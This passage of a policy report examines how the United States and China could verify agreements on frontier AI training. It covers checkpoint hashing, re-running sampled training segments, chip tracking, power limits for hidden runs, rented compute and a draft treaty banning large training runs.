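A stronger check uses the developer's own records. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*. It could compute a *hash* of each checkpoint and of the data and code used to reach it. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the file is altered and can't be used to recover the file's contents. The developer would send only the hashes to the other government. If the developer later changed its records, they would no longer match the hashes.

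Inspectors would then pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. They would repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint, using the declared data and code, to see whether it produced the later one. They would do this on a *trusted cluster*, a small set of computers that the inspecting side supplies and secures while the developer's side controls what information leaves the room. Ideally, only "pass" or "fail" would leave. Scher and Thiergart think building such a cluster would take one to six years, mainly because both governments would have to believe that nobody had tampered with the chips.

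Random sampling makes this affordable. If a share f of the segments is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance that they miss every false one is (1 − f)ⁿ. So:

chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the segments are false and inspectors check 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

| Share of segments that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
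|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

*Chance of finding at least one false segment.*

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and barely on the length of the run. If the developer divides the example run into 10,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat 3 percent of it, which would take 1,000 trusted chips 60 days. With 100,000 shorter segments, the same 300 checks would take six days, but the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints.

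The formula assumes that the developer can't predict which segments the inspectors will choose, so the developer has to hand over the hashes before anyone draws the sample.

It also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If that happens only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of catching a false segment, and reaching 95 percent takes about 600. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to construct records that pass without having done the declared training. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring a random starting point and a random order for the data. They could also test whether each checkpoint does better on the data it was supposedly just trained on, as models tend to do with recent examples. Researchers have tried these defences only in limited experiments. A random order also doesn't work well with reinforcement learning, in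 which the model produces its own data during training.

Honestly reported segments can fail a check too, because the same calculation may give slightly different results on different hardware. If 1 percent of them failed, inspectors running 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of falsely accusing an honest developer. Keeping that chance below 5 percent would require that no more than about one honestly reported segment in 6,000 fail. Inspectors would need a tolerance for small differences and a rule for repeating a failed check before reporting it to ministers.

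Sampling is also unlikely to catch a fraud that falsifies very few segments. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks will find it 3 percent of the time. Automatic tests that take little compute and cover every segment would help more than re-running a larger sample.

A six-monthly list with only the company, the country and a compute range wouldn't need most of these checks. Chip counts and power readings could often show whether a declared range was plausible. Re-running training becomes important if an agreement sets rules for how developers train a model or what data they use.

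### The six layers

Baker and colleagues sort the possible checks into six layers. Each layer could in principle be used to check both declared and undeclared runs, so one can back up another.

| Layer | What it could show | How ready it is | Time to build, by Scher and Thiergart's estimates | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data each chip ran | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably break them | 1–4 years | Weights and code, if the protection fails |
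| Taps on the network | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared run | Needs new devices and methods of analysis | 2–5 years | Samples of that data |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Whether declared runs are real and explain the computing used | Has unsolved technical problems | 1–3 years for sensors, 1–5 for re-running | Weights, data and code, which enter the trusted cluster |
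| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Could start soon | Under a year | Anything staff disclose beyond the agreed questions |
| Interviews with staff | Gaps in the official account | Could start soon | Under a year | The same |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and projects | Already in use | Under a year | Anything else the agencies find |

The estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of them. The work has not had that kind of backing in the two years since they published the estimates. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one of the main hardware approaches, and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for related work.

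Security features inside the chips would give the most complete record, because each chip would log what it ran. In at least one small trial, Britain's AI Security Institute used such features with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But the features would have to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in comparable Intel and AMD technologies. A software update may not fix a flaw in the hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

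Beijing would also have to trust chips designed in California, and Washington would have to trust chips designed by Huawei. Separate devices avoid some of this problem, because the two governments could design them together and take random samples apart. One design puts a small secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it.

Network taps collect far more data than anyone can store. At 100 gigabytes a second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record samples or process the data immediately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, proposes a way to fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust, which would remove one of the hardest requirements. Inspectors would still need a way to tell from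 the fingerprints whether the cluster ran the declared computation.

### Finding a run that nobody declared

How easily a government can hide a training run depends on the run's size. The table shows what it would take to finish a run in 180 days with chips like those in the example.

| Size of the run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,600 | About 2 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 16,000 | About 21 megawatts |
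| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 160,000 | About 210 megawatts |

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the world had about 500 data centres of more than 10 megawatts in 2023. Most did little or no AI work. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would fit in a smaller building than any of these, and satellites would almost certainly miss it. The site of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would look like many ordinary data centres. For a 10²⁷ FLOP run, satellites would probably detect the construction, cooling equipment and power lines, but their images can't show which chips are inside.

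So the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes sense for a list that is easy to compile, is too low to check by satellite. The problem will get worse, because each year chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before. A government could also spread a run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, where each centre draws about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Even if this made the run 30 percent more expensive, a government could afford it.

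They therefore recommend tracking chips instead of looking for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced AI chips when they wrote. If inspectors know how many chips those factories shipped, where the buyers installed them and how many have since worn out, they can calculate how many are missing. Older chips are harder to track because millions were already in use before anyone kept a register, and both governments would have to accept an estimate of where those are. As with Plan A, even a small percentage of missing chips could be enough for a large training run.

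Purchase records, payments and staff can also reveal an undisclosed project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. They propose that staff make short, regular visits to an office that the inspecting side has secured. Everyone would visit for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. The two governments would agree beforehand on the questions staff would be asked.

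Beijing and Washington seem unlikely to let each other's officials interview their best engineers every few months, because each would fear that the other was recruiting spies. A project that uses a small, loyal team might also stay hidden through many interviews, and fewer people need to know about it as AI takes over some of the engineering. But interviews and tip-offs need no new equipment, and they can expose attempts to cheat the technical checks, because the people who do the tampering know about it.

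Intelligence agencies will look for hidden projects whether or not there is an agreement. An agreement would give them a written declaration to compare with their findings. But an agency may be unable to expose a false declaration without revealing its source.

### Chinese chips and rented ones

Tracking chips works best when the inspecting country already has records of them. The United States has export records for American chips sold legally to China, but not for smuggled chips or those that Chinese companies design and make domestically. As China builds up its own chip industry, these records will cover a shrinking share of its computing power.

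To close that gap, inspectors would have to count chips at Chinese factories. They would almost certainly learn how many of the chips work, which American officials want to know when deciding where to tighten export controls. China would have good reason to refuse unless the United States gave up something substantial.

Checking a chip's location remotely has a similar limit. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the method as non-invasive and says existing technology would be enough to start using it. But the chip has to identify itself with a secret key, and an American inspector would have little reason to trust a key that a Chinese manufacturer had installed.

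Rented computing raises a different problem, because the chips may be in a country outside the agreement, where neither the United States nor China can send inspectors without that country's consent. The data centre's owner knows who rented chips, how many, and for how long. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners and host governments report this use, which would also help to show who was responsible for a violation.

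Washington's November 2026 licensing rule might make runs on rented chips easier to check than domestic ones. A Chinese company renting up to the rule's limit of about 750 H100s could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, roughly half the 10²⁵ threshold. Washington should therefore already learn about many of the larger rentals from licence applications, and it could compare them with the runs on China's list. This would test the list's honesty with little extra effort, but it would add to Beijing's worry that declarations could be used for export enforcement.

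Beijing has no comparable records of American chips. It could study satellite images, company accounts and American companies' announcements about their largest data centres. Production records from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would be much better. Scher and colleagues cite a useful precedent in the notes to their draft agreement. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

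### The most demanding version

That draft, published in November 2025, shows how far these checks could go. It aims to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. It bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report all its code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so each country could veto the other's training. Developers could use only methods on an approved list, and a joint technical body could pause a run that looked worrying.

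Governments would also have to locate existing chips and track new ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP but five years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP without anyone noticing, but it could not realistically reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the ban begins.

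That margin would shrink as training methods improved, so the draft also restricts research, which is far harder to inspect than chips. Many people who might support a register would find restrictions on research unacceptable.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the draft agreement the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that neither government currently wants such an agreement. They propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

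### Starting before the tools are ready

The technical layers are mostly not ready. Baker and colleagues say that governments could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and finds many of the same measures in several of them, but the field still lacks equipment that somebody has built and others have tried hard to defeat.

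*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a more basic objection. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves, but they have no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for verifying a promise to build only safe models, but a much smaller one for verifying a list of training runs, because inspectors can count chips and measure power use.

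Supporters can also point to precedents in nuclear arms control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI. START let each side keep watch at the gates of certain missile factories, and Scher and Thiergart suggest the same for data centres. Baker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), has argued that, with preparation, verifying AI agreements need be no harder than verifying nuclear arms agreements has been, but the preparation he had in mind has barely begun.

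A modest disclosure deal could work without most of these checks. The two governments could keep exchanging lists of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP but inspect only sites with at least 16,000 advanced chips, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in six months. Inspectors might visit three sites a year in each country, count a sample of the chips and read the meters. Smaller sites would be monitored only by intelligence agencies, if at all.

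Such checks would miss a determined state project, especially one in a military laboratory, but they might be enough for ordinary commercial runs. In the repeated game, a patient government that gains only moderately from cheating will comply if the yearly chance of detection is about 11 percent. Leaving a commercial run off the list would usually bring less than that moderate gain. The 11 percent figure no longer applies if a government thinks the run could decide the race.

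Developers could also start sealing their records now, before anyone can check them. Baker and colleagues note that stored records may deter cheating even while the tests are poor, because better tests may come later. A company that falsified a record in 2027 would have to worry about what inspectors could detect in 2030.

The United States could practise verification while enforcing its export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that tools built to check where exported chips are could later serve AI agreements, and they would be useful to Washington even if no agreement followed. China is unlikely to see American export enforcement as a neutral trial, so the two governments would also need to run a trial together. They could re-run part of the training of a small model whose developer has already published the weights, data and code. A leak from the trusted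 cluster would then reveal no secrets, and the governments would learn how often an accurate training record fails the test.
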